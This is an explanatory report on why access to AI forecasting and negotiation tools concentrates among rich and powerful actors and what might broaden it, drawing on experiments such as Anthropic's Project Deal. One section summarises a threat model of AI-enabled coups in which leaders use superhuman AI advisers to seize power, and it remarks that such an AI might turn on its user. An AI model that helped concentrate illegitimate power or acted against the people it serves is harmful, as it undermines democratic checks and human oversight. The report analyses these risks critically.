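# Spreading AI decision-making tools: why access tends to concentrate and what could broaden it

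## The claim, the tools and what counts as broad access

AI decision-making tools help a person or group understand a situation, predict what will happen, choose between options or reach agreement with others. A general chatbot can do some of this work, and several start-ups build products for one part of it, such as forecasting. By July 2026 a few AI forecasters had become about as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

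A tool that improves decisions is worth having, and in a contest it is worth more when the other side lacks it. For example, a company with good forecasts can negotiate a better contract with a town council that has none. So it matters who has the tools, which versions they have and how soon they get them, as well as how good the tools are. Prices may fall fast enough to broaden access without intervention. But the best versions may also stay with a few governments and companies, and some may be dangerous enough to justify restricting access to them.

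### The claim and its premises

Zershaaneh Qureshi (2025) makes a short case for deliberately spreading the tools in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to tackle pressing problems. Qureshi is answering the objection that people could use better forecasting and negotiation to do harm, and that a group that had such tools when others didn't could gain an illegitimate strategic advantage or, in an extreme case, seize power. The answer starts from a guess that few people set out to do harm. On this view, most bad decisions come from misunderstanding, poor foresight or a failure to agree, and the tools would reduce all three.

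Qureshi gave a different answer for the extreme cases, arguing that unless something intervenes, "the most powerful actors will have access to better technologies than everyone else". Making the tools widely accessible and equipping key institutions to use them could stop any single group from gaining a dangerous lead, but this may take dedicated effort from society.

The passage runs to four sentences and offers no evidence for the default it describes. It is also hedged, with a "could" and a "may" in the places that carry the weight. Judging it means pulling apart the things it assumes, of which there are at least five:

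1. Some of the tools give a relative advantage, meaning a benefit that comes from having a better tool than a rival and that shrinks when the rival gets the same tool.
2. Left alone, the most powerful actors will have better tools than everyone else, and the gap will last long enough to do damage.
3. Other people and institutions can turn access into better decisions once they have it.
4. Dedicated effort can widen access further, or faster, than competition and falling prices would.
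5. Wider access does more good than harm, at least for most of the tools.

Each of these claims could be false while the others hold. If forecasting helped every user and harmed nobody else, a lead in forecasting would not be dangerous, and the case for spreading it would rest on ordinary fairness. If cheap systems caught up with expensive ones within weeks, access would still concentrate by default, but only briefly. And a parliament might receive an excellent tool and ignore it.

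Qureshi partly concedes the fourth premise elsewhere in the article, granting that companies will build the tools to some extent anyway because they can sell them. But effort could still get tools built sooner, and it could go toward tools that the market pays little for. Traders will pay for financial forecasts, for example, while far fewer customers will pay for a tool that helps people reason about ethics. Whether the tools will exist is a separate question from who gets them, since a company could build a superb forecaster and sell it only to hedge funds. Someone who expects companies to build everything worth building can therefore still accept the claim about access.

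### Tools for finding out and tools for agreeing

Qureshi drew heavily on *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt had published six months earlier with Forethought. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society might handle the arrival of very capable AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt asked which uses of AI would lower existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They found three promising groups. Epistemic applications help people see what is true or likely. Coordination-enabling applications help groups with different interests work together. Risk-targeted applications address one danger, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA that could start a pandemic. Qureshi kept the first two groups, and 80,000 Hours set the third aside because it does not directly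 improve human decision making in general.

The Forethought paper is mostly about timing. It mainly recommends speeding up helpful applications so that they arrive before the dangers they address. But Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warned that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power at everyone else's expense, a concern close to the one behind Qureshi's claim.

The company Cassi AI's forecaster is a good example of an epistemic tool because the Forecasting Research Institute has described how it works. Given a question about the future, the system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current information, and discards whatever is stale or irrelevant. Several AI models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce the final probability. In July 2026 this system led the institute's tournament, and its accuracy was statistically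 indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The comparison is weakened by the age of the human data, since the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since.

A more recent test does not have that problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots answered the same questions. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance given how much scores varied between questions. The two results agree closely enough to conclude that a buyer who picks the right system now gets forecasts of roughly professional quality. Previously, hiring a team of superforecasters cost thousands of dollars and took weeks, as *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) recalled.

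Coordination tools are less mature, and the clearest accounts of them are still sketches. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes automated negotiation, in which an AI system bargains for each party while a neutral system looks for agreements using information the parties keep secret from one another. Suppose two governments share a river. Each tells the neutral system how much water it needs in a dry year, what it would pay for more, and which concessions its parliament would reject. The system tries thousands of packages combining water, money and electricity from a dam, then proposes one that both governments prefer to no deal, without revealing either's limits to the other. A related tool would check afterwards that both were keeping to the agreement.

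Broad access means something different for each group of tools. A government can benefit from a forecasting tool even if no other government has one. A neutral negotiator, however, is useless until both governments in a negotiation trust it, so its makers have a reason to spread it. But if only one side has a strong negotiating system, that side may use it to bargain harder, gaining a relative advantage rather than improving coordination.

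### Models, weights and running costs

Nearly all of these tools rely on a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A developer sets these numbers by training the program on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models that exist at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Unreleased models matter for access because a developer can use one while its customers still have the previous model.

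An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own or rented hardware. With other models, users send requests to the developer's computers, on terms the developer can change.

Running cost is the price of the computing a model uses each time it works on a task. It excludes the cost of training, which the developer pays before anyone uses the model. A single chatbot answer costs very little to run. A forecasting tool that writes sub-questions, searches for evidence and consults several models costs more, and for some tasks a user can get a better answer by paying for more computing. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), which covers forecasting, scenario planning and the analysis of public intelligence, warns that if larger budgets keep buying better results from such tools, the actors who can afford the strongest foresight could use it to outmanoeuvre everyone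 else.

A tool also includes scaffolding around the model, the software that divides up a task, fetches information and passes results from one step to the next. When Scott Alexander published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in July 2026, Metaculus's chart showed well-known models without specialised scaffolds approaching the site's crowd forecast but still far behind its professional forecasters. By November, Alexander put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised forecasters. An ordinary chatbot subscription is therefore useful, but it lags behind what a specialised firm can sell.

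### Availability, quality, quantity and time

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer measure than counting subscriptions. It divides unequal access into three dimensions: availability, quality and quantity. The paper is about AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with considerable independence, and it distinguishes them from tools because an agent acts as a delegate. In this report, "tool" also includes agents that people use to make decisions, and the three dimensions apply fairly well to this wider category.

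Availability is whether an actor can use a tool. Sharp and colleagues split it into two layers. The tool must be offered to the actor, which depends on whether a company sells it where the actor is, the law permits it and the necessary infrastructure exists. The actor must also be able to take up the offer, which depends on price, digital skills, language and ease of use. A tool sold in Ethiopia that works badly in Amharic is not fully available to many people there. Some people and organisations also decline to use AI on principle or for practical reasons, so low use is not always a sign of a barrier.

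Quality has five parts in their account:

- Core intelligence is the system's knowledge and its ability to reason, plan and solve problems.
- Speed covers how fast the system responds and how much data it can process.
- Reliability is how consistently it performs from one task to the next.
- Tool use, in their terminology, is its connection to other systems, such as databases, live data feeds and software through which it can act.
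- Disposition is its behavioural tendencies. An aggressive system may do well in a negotiation and badly at customer service.

These can change independently. Falling running costs might give everyone a capable model while a few companies still control the databases that make it informative. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and connections to matter most for inequality. Connections deserve particular attention for decision-making tools, because two offices with the same model will reach different conclusions about a budget if only one can give it the tax records.

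Quantity is how many copies of a tool an actor can run. With more copies, a user can pursue several lines of analysis at once and search more widely. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved results, with larger gains on harder tasks. But the gains depend on variety. Copies that closely resemble one another produce overlapping work, and returns can fall off sharply, whereas a varied group of modest agents may beat one stronger agent. Larger numbers also don't generally make up for poor quality. Wilson reported that in the Metaculus contest a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question, while a team of the best ten nearly tied with them. This suggests that knowing which forecasters to trust is worth more than having many of them, though the bots had many different makers, so the result is only a loose guide to what one organisation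 would get from running many copies of its own tool.

The time of access matters as well as these three. If one rival has a tool while a treaty is being negotiated and the other receives it only after the signing, their access was unequal when it mattered, even if they end up with identical tools. Forethought observed that when AI progresses quickly, a small difference in time can become a large difference in capability. Roughly, the gap between two users is the delay multiplied by the speed of progress, so a six-month delay produces twice the gap when progress is twice as fast. For example, the bot team on Metaculus trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but had almost closed the gap by summer 2026. The comparison is approximate because the questions differed between seasons, but an organisation running a year behind would have been relying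 on a tool that professionals beat decisively.

None of the four measures captures what users do with the answers. Sharp and colleagues note that results also depend on how well people fit the system into their work, how they supervise it and what they already know about the subject. The third premise requires effective use, meaning use that improves decisions, and equal access does not guarantee it.

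### Using the tools and having a say over them

Companies often describe wider access as "democratising" AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that the word covers four separate things: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, sharing the profits, and giving more people influence over how society governs it, including who may use or develop a system at all.

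It is easy to confuse broad use of an AI system with a broad say in how it is run. A company could give its chatbot to every adult in a country and still decide alone what the chatbot will discuss, what it will cost next year and when to withdraw it. The two can also conflict. For example, if the public chose through a fair procedure to restrict a system, respecting that choice would reduce its use. Seger and colleagues hold that governance should then come first, because wide use is good only insofar as it serves the people it affects. They suggest the plainer phrase "broad accessibility" for the narrower claim that everyone should be able to use something.

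They also point out that people can share in the benefits of a system without operating it. Their example is an AI system for drug discovery, which relatively few researchers need and which someone could use to find new poisons. A designated laboratory could run it and release the medicines. Similarly, a public statistical office could run an expensive forecaster and publish its predictions. The public would then have the forecasts but could not choose the questions, and the owner of a private forecaster would keep an advantage on any question the office had not thought to ask.

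### Three things broad access might be for

Broad access can serve quite different purposes, and a policy that achieves one may do little for the others.

A government might want everyone to have a minimum level of access. Sharp and colleagues discuss a version of this, "universal basic agency", which treats access to AI agents as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something that people need whatever their plans in life and to which justice therefore entitles them. To meet the minimum, people must be able to use agents of sufficient quality and get results from them. Others can have any amount above the minimum, so a government would check progress by looking at the worst-served person.

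Parity between rivals is a more demanding aim in that it requires the gap between two sides to be small, whether they are states in a negotiation, companies in a lawsuit or parties in an election. It is less demanding about quality, since two sides with equally poor tools are at parity, and giving both the same improvement leaves the gap unchanged. The worry behind parity is that a lead could reinforce itself. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a danger of "epistemic power concentration", in which whoever has the best tools turns better information into money or political success and so stays ahead.

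The remaining aim is to equip the bodies that check power, such as courts, legislatures, auditors and the press. This aim is met if they can understand and challenge a particular decision in time to affect it, which does not require them to match the organisations they watch. An audit office examining one contract needs far fewer copies of a tool than a ministry that signs a thousand, but its tool must be good enough to find the errors and it must be able to see the ministry's records.

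Qureshi's wording fits parity and checks better than a minimum, since the stated purpose is to keep any one group from gaining a dangerous lead. A minimum might help by making citizens harder to mislead, but a country could reach it and still have one actor far ahead. Forethought distinguishes raising the floor, by improving everyone's grasp of what is true, from raising the ceiling, by improving the thinking of those who already see most clearly, and leaves open which of them good outcomes require. A respectable argument for caring less about breadth is that, if a handful of people will make the decisive choices about AI whatever anyone does, they should have the best tools available, even if that widens the gap. How convincing this is depends on how much one trusts those people.

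### Four organisations with the same chatbot

In an invented example, an AI developer asks the national government to subsidise a data centre outside a small town. The finance ministry has to work out what the subsidy will cost, the opposition party's research office has a week to prepare a response to the plan, and the local newspaper wants to know how the data centre would affect the town. All four organisations pay for the same well-known chatbot, so a survey of AI adoption would record full and equal access.

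Each of them also wants to know how the deal could go wrong. Forethought has sketched a scenario-planning tool for this sort of question. The user describes a plan, and the system simulates hundreds of ways events could unfold, then looks for patterns and turning points. Suppose each simulated future costs $2 in computing. Everything in the table below, including the budgets, is an assumption.

| | AI developer | Finance ministry | Opposition research office | Local newspaper |
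|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Every model it has made, and staff who know how to use them | The chatbot; anything else must pass security and legal review | Anything on the market within its budget; no specialist on staff | The chatbot; one reporter who is learning as she goes |
| Quality | Newest model, connected to its own cost and demand data | Good model, connected to tax and spending records | Good model, public documents only | Cheapest version, with usage limits; public documents only |
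| Quantity | 5,000 simulated futures | 500 | 30 | 10 |
| Time | Before public release | Months after release | On the day of release | When the new model reaches the cheapest plan |

Suppose that in one simulated future out of a hundred, demand for computing falls, the developer leaves, and the town is left paying for a power line that nobody uses. The chance of seeing this outcome at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10 per cent for the newspaper's 10 runs, 26 per cent for the research office's 30, and more than 99 per cent for the ministry's 500. The ministry should see the outcome about five times, enough to start asking what causes it. The developer, with 5,000 runs, should see it about fifty times and can study which contract terms would leave the town with the bill. All of this assumes that the simulations resemble the world. If the model is wrong about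 power lines, running it more times will not correct the error.

The weaker parties have still gained something. A research office that could never have paid a team of superforecasters can now get a decent forecast in an afternoon, and Sharp and colleagues stress that widely accessible systems may reduce old disadvantages by doing work that used to need costly experts. The research office is better off than it was before, but it may have lost ground to the developer, which gained more. The newspaper also has no analysts to fall back on. Sharp and colleagues expect people with few alternatives to rely on AI systems most heavily, which leaves them most exposed when a service is poor or goes down.

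Which remedy makes sense depends on the aim. If the aim is a minimum for everyone, the four organisations may already have reached it. If the aim is parity with the developer, the newspaper could not reach it at any plausible price, and has little reason to try because the two are not competing for the same thing. Parity makes more sense for the ministry, which negotiates with the developer. The ministry has the records and a fair budget, and its main problem is that its tools arrive months late. If the aim is to check power, the cheapest improvement might require no new tools. If the ministry published its 500 simulated futures and the assumptions behind them, the research office and the newspaper could both read about the power line before the vote.

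## When one side's better tool leaves the other side worse off

In many everyday uses of epistemic tools, one person's better tool doesn't leave anyone else worse off. A patient who uses a chatbot to check a claim about a new drug is no worse informed just because another patient has a better chatbot.

In a contest, some or all of what one side gains comes from the other. An election has one winner, so a tool that improves one candidate's chances reduces the others' combined chances by the same amount. A lawsuit over a fixed sum is similar, although both sides save money if a good forecast of the verdict persuades them to settle early. Lobbyists compete for officials' limited attention. Sharp and colleagues worry that well-resourced groups could use swarms of agents to overwhelm public consultations, which would harm people who wrote their own letters, even though nobody stopped them from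 writing.

The same tool can benefit its user with or without leaving others worse off. A hurricane forecast helps a family decide when to leave home, usually without harming the neighbours. A trader who buys on that forecast profits at the expense of whoever sold too cheaply. Whether having a better tool is dangerous to others therefore depends on what people do with it.

### A bargain worth 120

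Bargaining lies between these cases because the two sides can enlarge the total and still fight over how to divide it. Suppose two firms are negotiating a joint project worth 100 to them together, which they would split equally without AI. AI tools help them find a better plan worth 120, but the firm with the better negotiator takes 60 per cent, leaving the other with 48 instead of 50.

| | Total | Better-equipped firm | Weaker firm |
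|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tools | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Unequal tools | 120 | 72 | 48 |
| Equal tools | 120 | 60 | 60 |

The weaker firm ends up 2 worse off than before the tools arrived, and 12 worse off than it would be with equal tools. It is worse off than before whenever its share of the total drops below 50/120, or about 42 per cent. If the tools had raised the total to 150, its share could have dropped to a third before it lost anything. The better-equipped firm earns 12 more than it would with equal tools, so it has a reason to keep its tool to itself.

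AI tools can reasonably be expected to increase the total gains from bargaining. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to dramatically cut transaction costs, the time and money people spend finding partners and reaching deals. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three, and average gains were highest when people could delegate the bargaining to an AI.

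The example also assumes that the two firms start out equal, but many bargains are already lopsided. A tenant facing a landlord's lawyer might get only 35 out of 100 today. If a cheap agent helps the tenant get 40 per cent of 120, the tenant has 48 and is 13 better off, even though the landlord still has the better agent. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) hope for results of this kind. They argue that agents could give ordinary people the sort of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mainly to the wealthy, such as challenging unfair charges or negotiating terms. But this depends on whether online platforms let the agents in, and many currently block automated visitors.

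### Project Deal

The most realistic test so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which used real people's belongings. In December 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, and how they wanted their agents to behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without checking with anyone.

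Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants did not know about this difference. They later exchanged their goods according to the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

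In the mixed markets, people completed 2.07 more deals on average with Opus than with Haiku, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Anthropic compared each person's results with Opus to their own results with Haiku, so that someone with unusually desirable things to sell could not distort the result. For the same item, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more than one with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. In one case, the same buyer bought the same broken folding bike for $65 when Opus was selling it and for $38 when Haiku was.

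These average effects amount to about 13 per cent of the mean price of $20.05 for sellers and 12 per cent for buyers. Each is more than a fifth of the median price of $12, but the mean is a fairer comparison for an average effect. The estimates may be too high because the agents chose which deals to pursue, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have found better opportunities. Items offered by Opus were about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference was not statistically significant.

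The participants barely noticed this. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and Opus's deals averaged 4.05 while Haiku's averaged 4.06. They had a better chance of spotting the difference than a real customer would, because the survey showed them their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. However, this ranking is weak evidence that people could not tell the difference. With a group this small, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Someone might also reasonably prefer a market where they sold a lamp too cheaply but got a book they really wanted.

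Asking for an aggressive agent made little difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic controlled for asking price. Buyers who wanted an aggressive agent paid no less than other buyers.

Anthropic describes the project as a pilot with self-selected participants. They were colleagues trading spare belongings, with little reason to exploit one another. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Anthropic also sells both of the models it compared. The real exchange used the results of a market in which every agent ran on Opus, so nobody lost money by having Haiku.

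The results show that people did worse with Haiku than they would have done with Opus, which corresponds to getting 48 instead of 60 in the bargaining example. They cannot show whether people did worse than they would have done without AI, which would be 48 instead of 50, because Anthropic ran no market in which people haggled for themselves. Most participants said they would do it again and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service, so many probably gained something even with the weaker model.

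### Other tests of unequal negotiators

An earlier experiment by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar pattern in simulated sales. They had nine models negotiate the prices of 50 products, spanning electronics, vehicles and real estate, with one another and with copies of themselves. They tested five buyer budgets for each product, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Any saving for the buyer was an equal loss for the seller.

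Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of having a weaker agent in 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing they compared. Their baseline was DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, negotiating with itself. Buyers with weaker models paid 1 to 2 per cent more than in the baseline, while sellers with weaker models received 7 to 14 per cent less. The researchers describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, but they calculated it from the prices paid. A seller's costs don't fall with the price, so the loss of profit would be proportionally larger. Across the whole experiment, the choice of seller model also mattered more than the choice of buyer model. The average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by up to 14.9 points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

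Some of the weaker models' losses were blunders. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, broke its buyer's budget about 12 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyer agents revealed their budgets when the seller asked and then agreed to pay more than the list price. Broad access to decent tools would solve this problem, however good the shops' agents were, but shoppers whose competent agents kept losing to stronger ones would still need an upgrade every time the shop got one.

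Results from 2026 are mixed. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) again found substantial gaps between models, across more than 110 buying and selling tasks. But *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra) found that better models made "not much of a difference". Participants in that study wrote instructions for agents that negotiated over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could find a similar car for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. People earned a larger bonus when their agents won more of it.

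In that experiment too, people got unequal results, although their agents all used the same model. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that outcomes were, if anything, more spread out than when people bargained for themselves. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers, reports that the variance was 16.5 per cent higher in a comparison of 299 people who wrote instructions for agents and 304 who bargained directly. It attributes about 73 per cent of the variation in how agents split the money to who wrote the instructions.

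The Camry result seems to contradict Project Deal's, where the model mattered and the instructions hardly did, but the tasks were quite different. The Camry negotiation is over one number within a known range, so a more capable model has little room to do better. In Project Deal, the agents had to search more than 500 listings for things their owners might want. The people selling the Camry could also test and refine their instructions, and the study compared everything they wrote, whereas Anthropic tested only whether asking for aggression helped. Anthropic's finding on aggression agrees with a result from an international competition held in February 2025, where cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse than warm ones, according to MIT Sloan.

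A specialised program may negotiate better than the most advanced general model. Qian and Zhu (2026) compared 216 people, several frontier models and custom-built Bayesian agents, which use the rules of probability to update their estimates, in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents gained the most, by making aggressive offers that the others often rejected. Frontier models gained about as much as people did. So a small organisation with the right specialised program might out-bargain a rich one with a general chatbot, at least when the negotiation is simple enough to describe as a game.

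Many studies of automated negotiators test one agent against one other. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) points out that such tests can't show how an agent behaves against several rivals at once, and that testing under one market condition can't show what happens when goods become scarce. Both rivalry and scarcity could greatly affect how much a poor agent harms its user. Someone buying a fridge can turn to another shop, but someone looking for a flat in a city with almost none to rent can't count on finding another.

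### From a better price to political power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, makes a much larger claim about unequal tools, concerning AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. A few company executives or government officials might become the only people with full use of such a system, perhaps by restricting everyone else's access on security grounds. They would then have the equivalent of an enormous expert staff that nobody else could match.

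Some routes to a seizure of power depend on hacking military systems or secretly building weapons, and have little to do with decision-making tools. But one route depends on advice. A head of state could use an AI system to plan how to win elections by large margins, build alliances, exploit legal loopholes and remove checks on the office while keeping each step deniable. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a leader does this until he has enough influence over public opinion to dissolve the legislature without meaningful opposition. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same capabilities, different actors could keep each other in check, so it recommends sharing them. On this account, the danger comes more from exclusive access than from the capability itself.

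It is tempting to see Project Deal as a small, early case of the same thing. But the experiments support only the claim that a better model can sometimes win more in a negotiation over price. Getting from there to political power would take at least five further steps, none of which the experiments support:

1. Small gains would have to accumulate. The markets in Project Deal lasted a week at most, and nobody could use their winnings to buy a better agent for the next round.
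2. Skill at haggling would have to carry over to politics. A price negotiation has a clear score and is soon over, whereas a plan to weaken a court may take years and give the planner little feedback along the way.
3. A modest lead would have to become an overwhelming one. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Qwen models got better deals, but the largest they tested had 32 billion parameters. A trend among small models is a poor guide to what a system better than any human expert could do.
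4. Advice would have to become control. Participants in Project Deal had agreed in advance that their agents could make deals for them. Soldiers, judges and voters have made no such promise to a president's AI adviser.
5. Opponents would have to respond too late or not at all. Participants in Project Deal could not step in during a negotiation, switch to a better agent or change the rules of the market.

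These gaps don't refute Forethought's argument, which doesn't rest on bargaining experiments. Its April 2025 paper says the danger requires AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. But because of these gaps, a $27 difference in the price of a broken bike adds almost no support to the argument, which has to rest on its reasoning about much more powerful systems.

### What limits a better adviser

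Having a better AI adviser doesn't give anyone the authority to act on its advice. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but concedes that having very good AI "doesn't automatically put you in charge of key institutions". People who have power now will try hard to keep it, and in a democracy they include voters, civil society and the media. Military coups almost never happen in mature democracies. There may also be a low limit on how persuasive any AI system can be. Anyone who plans to seize power with an AI system they don't fully trust has to consider that it might turn on them.

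Similar limits apply in ordinary contests. A law that cancels unfair contract terms protects customers however skilfully an agent got them to accept those terms. Competition also helps the weaker side. In the bargaining example, if another company offered the weaker firm a deal worth 50, the firm could refuse 48, and its better-equipped partner would have to offer at least 50 to keep the project.

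However, these limits protect a customer from a shop better than they protect a legislature from a president. The state can usually force a shop to obey, but a president may control many of the people who would enforce the limits. Forethought notes that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would remove that shortage, and a leader could then enforce existing laws selectively against opponents.

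Resistance also depends on people noticing that they are losing power. 80,000 Hours expects them to defend it if they notice, and warns that whoever is gaining it will have reasons to hide this. Project Deal's fairness ratings are a poor guide here, because a few dollars lost on a bag of ping-pong balls is much easier to overlook than the closure of a parliament. A series of small legal changes, each with a plausible justification, would be harder to spot than a closure. An opposition party with an AI adviser nearly as good as the president's could ask it what a new emergency rule would permit and get a useful answer before the vote.

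## Why the most powerful actors get the best tools by default

Richer and better-connected users generally get more out of an AI model, and often get it sooner, even though its developer can serve the same model to a prime minister and a school pupil. This can happen without anyone trying to exclude the rest. Developers charge more for heavier use, test a model before they sell it, and build what paying customers want. They also compete for users, which encourages them to broaden access.

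### What a more expensive plan buys

OpenAI sells individuals access to ChatGPT at several price levels. In January 2026, the most expensive plan listed in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* cost $200 a month. By late October, the company also had one at $500, according to its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes what free and Plus users got in August.

| Plan | US price per month | What it offered | Date |
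|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Unlimited text chats with the model GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 |
| Go | $8 | Ten times the free plan's messages, uploads and images | January 2026 |
| Plus | $20 (January price) | A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider for how long it thinks | August 2026 |
| Pro 100 | $100 | Pro models and deep research | October 2026 |
| Pro 200 | $200 | The same, with more usage | October 2026 |
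| Pro 500 | $500 | The most usage, plus the Ultrafast mode | October 2026 |

All three Pro plans include OpenAI's Pro models, so the most expensive, which costs $400 more than the cheapest, mainly offers more usage and speed. Ultrafast mode uses up a plan's allowance at eight times the standard rate, after which the user pays for credits at six times the standard rate. A negotiator with ten minutes to answer an offer might gladly pay that. When Ultrafast launched, users on cheaper plans could not get access to it by buying credits.

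Businesses can spend far more. OpenAI charges some of them by the token, a fragment of text roughly the size of a short word. Asking a model to reason harder can raise the bill by using more tokens, though the price per token stays the same. OpenAI offers two of its models, GPT-5.5 Rosalind Discovery and GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research, only on select plans for large organisations, so money alone is not always enough to get access.

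Computing can also run short. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI stopped selling new $200 subscriptions because demand for its model GPT-6 Astra was so high, according to Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*. For nearly three weeks, new subscribers could buy nothing above the $100 plan. When the $200 plan returned, its usage allowance was about half what it had been, measured at the prices OpenAI charges software developers. OpenAI said cheaper models and the end of a five-hour usage cap should make up for this. During such a shortage, the developer decides who waits and can keep as much computing as it likes for its own staff.

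### Ten attempts at one problem

Extra usage can produce better answers as well as more of them. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 30 per cent of the time, and the user can reliably check each answer. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so at least one succeeds about 97 per cent of the time. In general, if one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

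If each attempt costs $5, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Budget | Attempts | Problem solved 30% of the time | Problem solved 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | 30% | 1% |
| $50 | 10 | 97% | 10% |
| $500 | 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| $5,000 | 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A user with $50 does nearly as well as a user with $5,000 on the easier problem, but the two are 90 points apart on the harder one. Money therefore matters most on problems at the limit of what a model can do. As models improve, a problem can move from the right-hand column towards the left-hand one, which would shrink the richer user's advantage on that problem, though there will be harder problems to spend the money on.

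The table is too optimistic because it assumes that every problem of a given kind is equally hard. At the opposite extreme, if a model always solves 30 per cent of problems and never solves the others, its average is still 30 per cent, but ten attempts do no better than one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula gives an upper limit whenever success rates differ between problems.

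*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how far below the limit a real model can fall. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an old and small open-weight model, solved problems from a mathematics test 27 per cent of the time on average. By the formula, ten attempts at a problem should have produced at least one right answer 96 per cent of the time. They did so only 61 per cent of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model would have helped less than one might hope, because the one Iyengar compared with Llama tended to fail on the same problems.

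A right answer is also of little use to someone who cannot recognise it. One common substitute for a checker is to choose the answer the model gives most often. With enough attempts, Llama produced at least one right answer for 98 per cent of the problems, but this vote picked the right one only about 43 per cent of the time. Bay and Yearick point out that when the most common answer is wrong, further attempts only make it more likely to win. They found that the vote settles within a few dozen attempts.

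A trained checker can also fail to pick better answers when given more attempts to choose from. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 attempts to 16 on a hard set of problems raised the chance that at least one was right from 60 to 69 per cent. The checker's choice was still right 38 per cent of the time, so a user would have paid for twice as many attempts and gained practically nothing.

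Iyengar's formula for imperfect checkers explains why this happens. Suppose the checker passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and the user picks at random from whatever passes. In the 30 per cent example, each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 7 per cent chance of producing a wrong one that passes. Only 30 of every 37 passing answers are right, so the success rate cannot exceed 81 per cent. It reaches 80 per cent after ten attempts, and the next thousand add about one point. Adding more checkers may not help much, because they often make the same mistakes. In one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

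Software and mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, since a programmer can run tests and a mathematician can use a proof checker. Most decisions are harder to check. If a foreign ministry asks an AI tool ten times whether a ceasefire will last until March, it gets ten probabilities and cannot tell which is best until March. Averaging them would smooth out random differences, but if all ten relied on the same false news report, the average would be wrong too.

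For many decision-making tools, buying more attempts gives a rich user a smaller advantage than the simple calculation suggests, but that user can still spend the money on better checking. An investment bank can have an analyst test each AI-written analysis against the bank's own records, while a residents' association may have neither the analyst nor the records.

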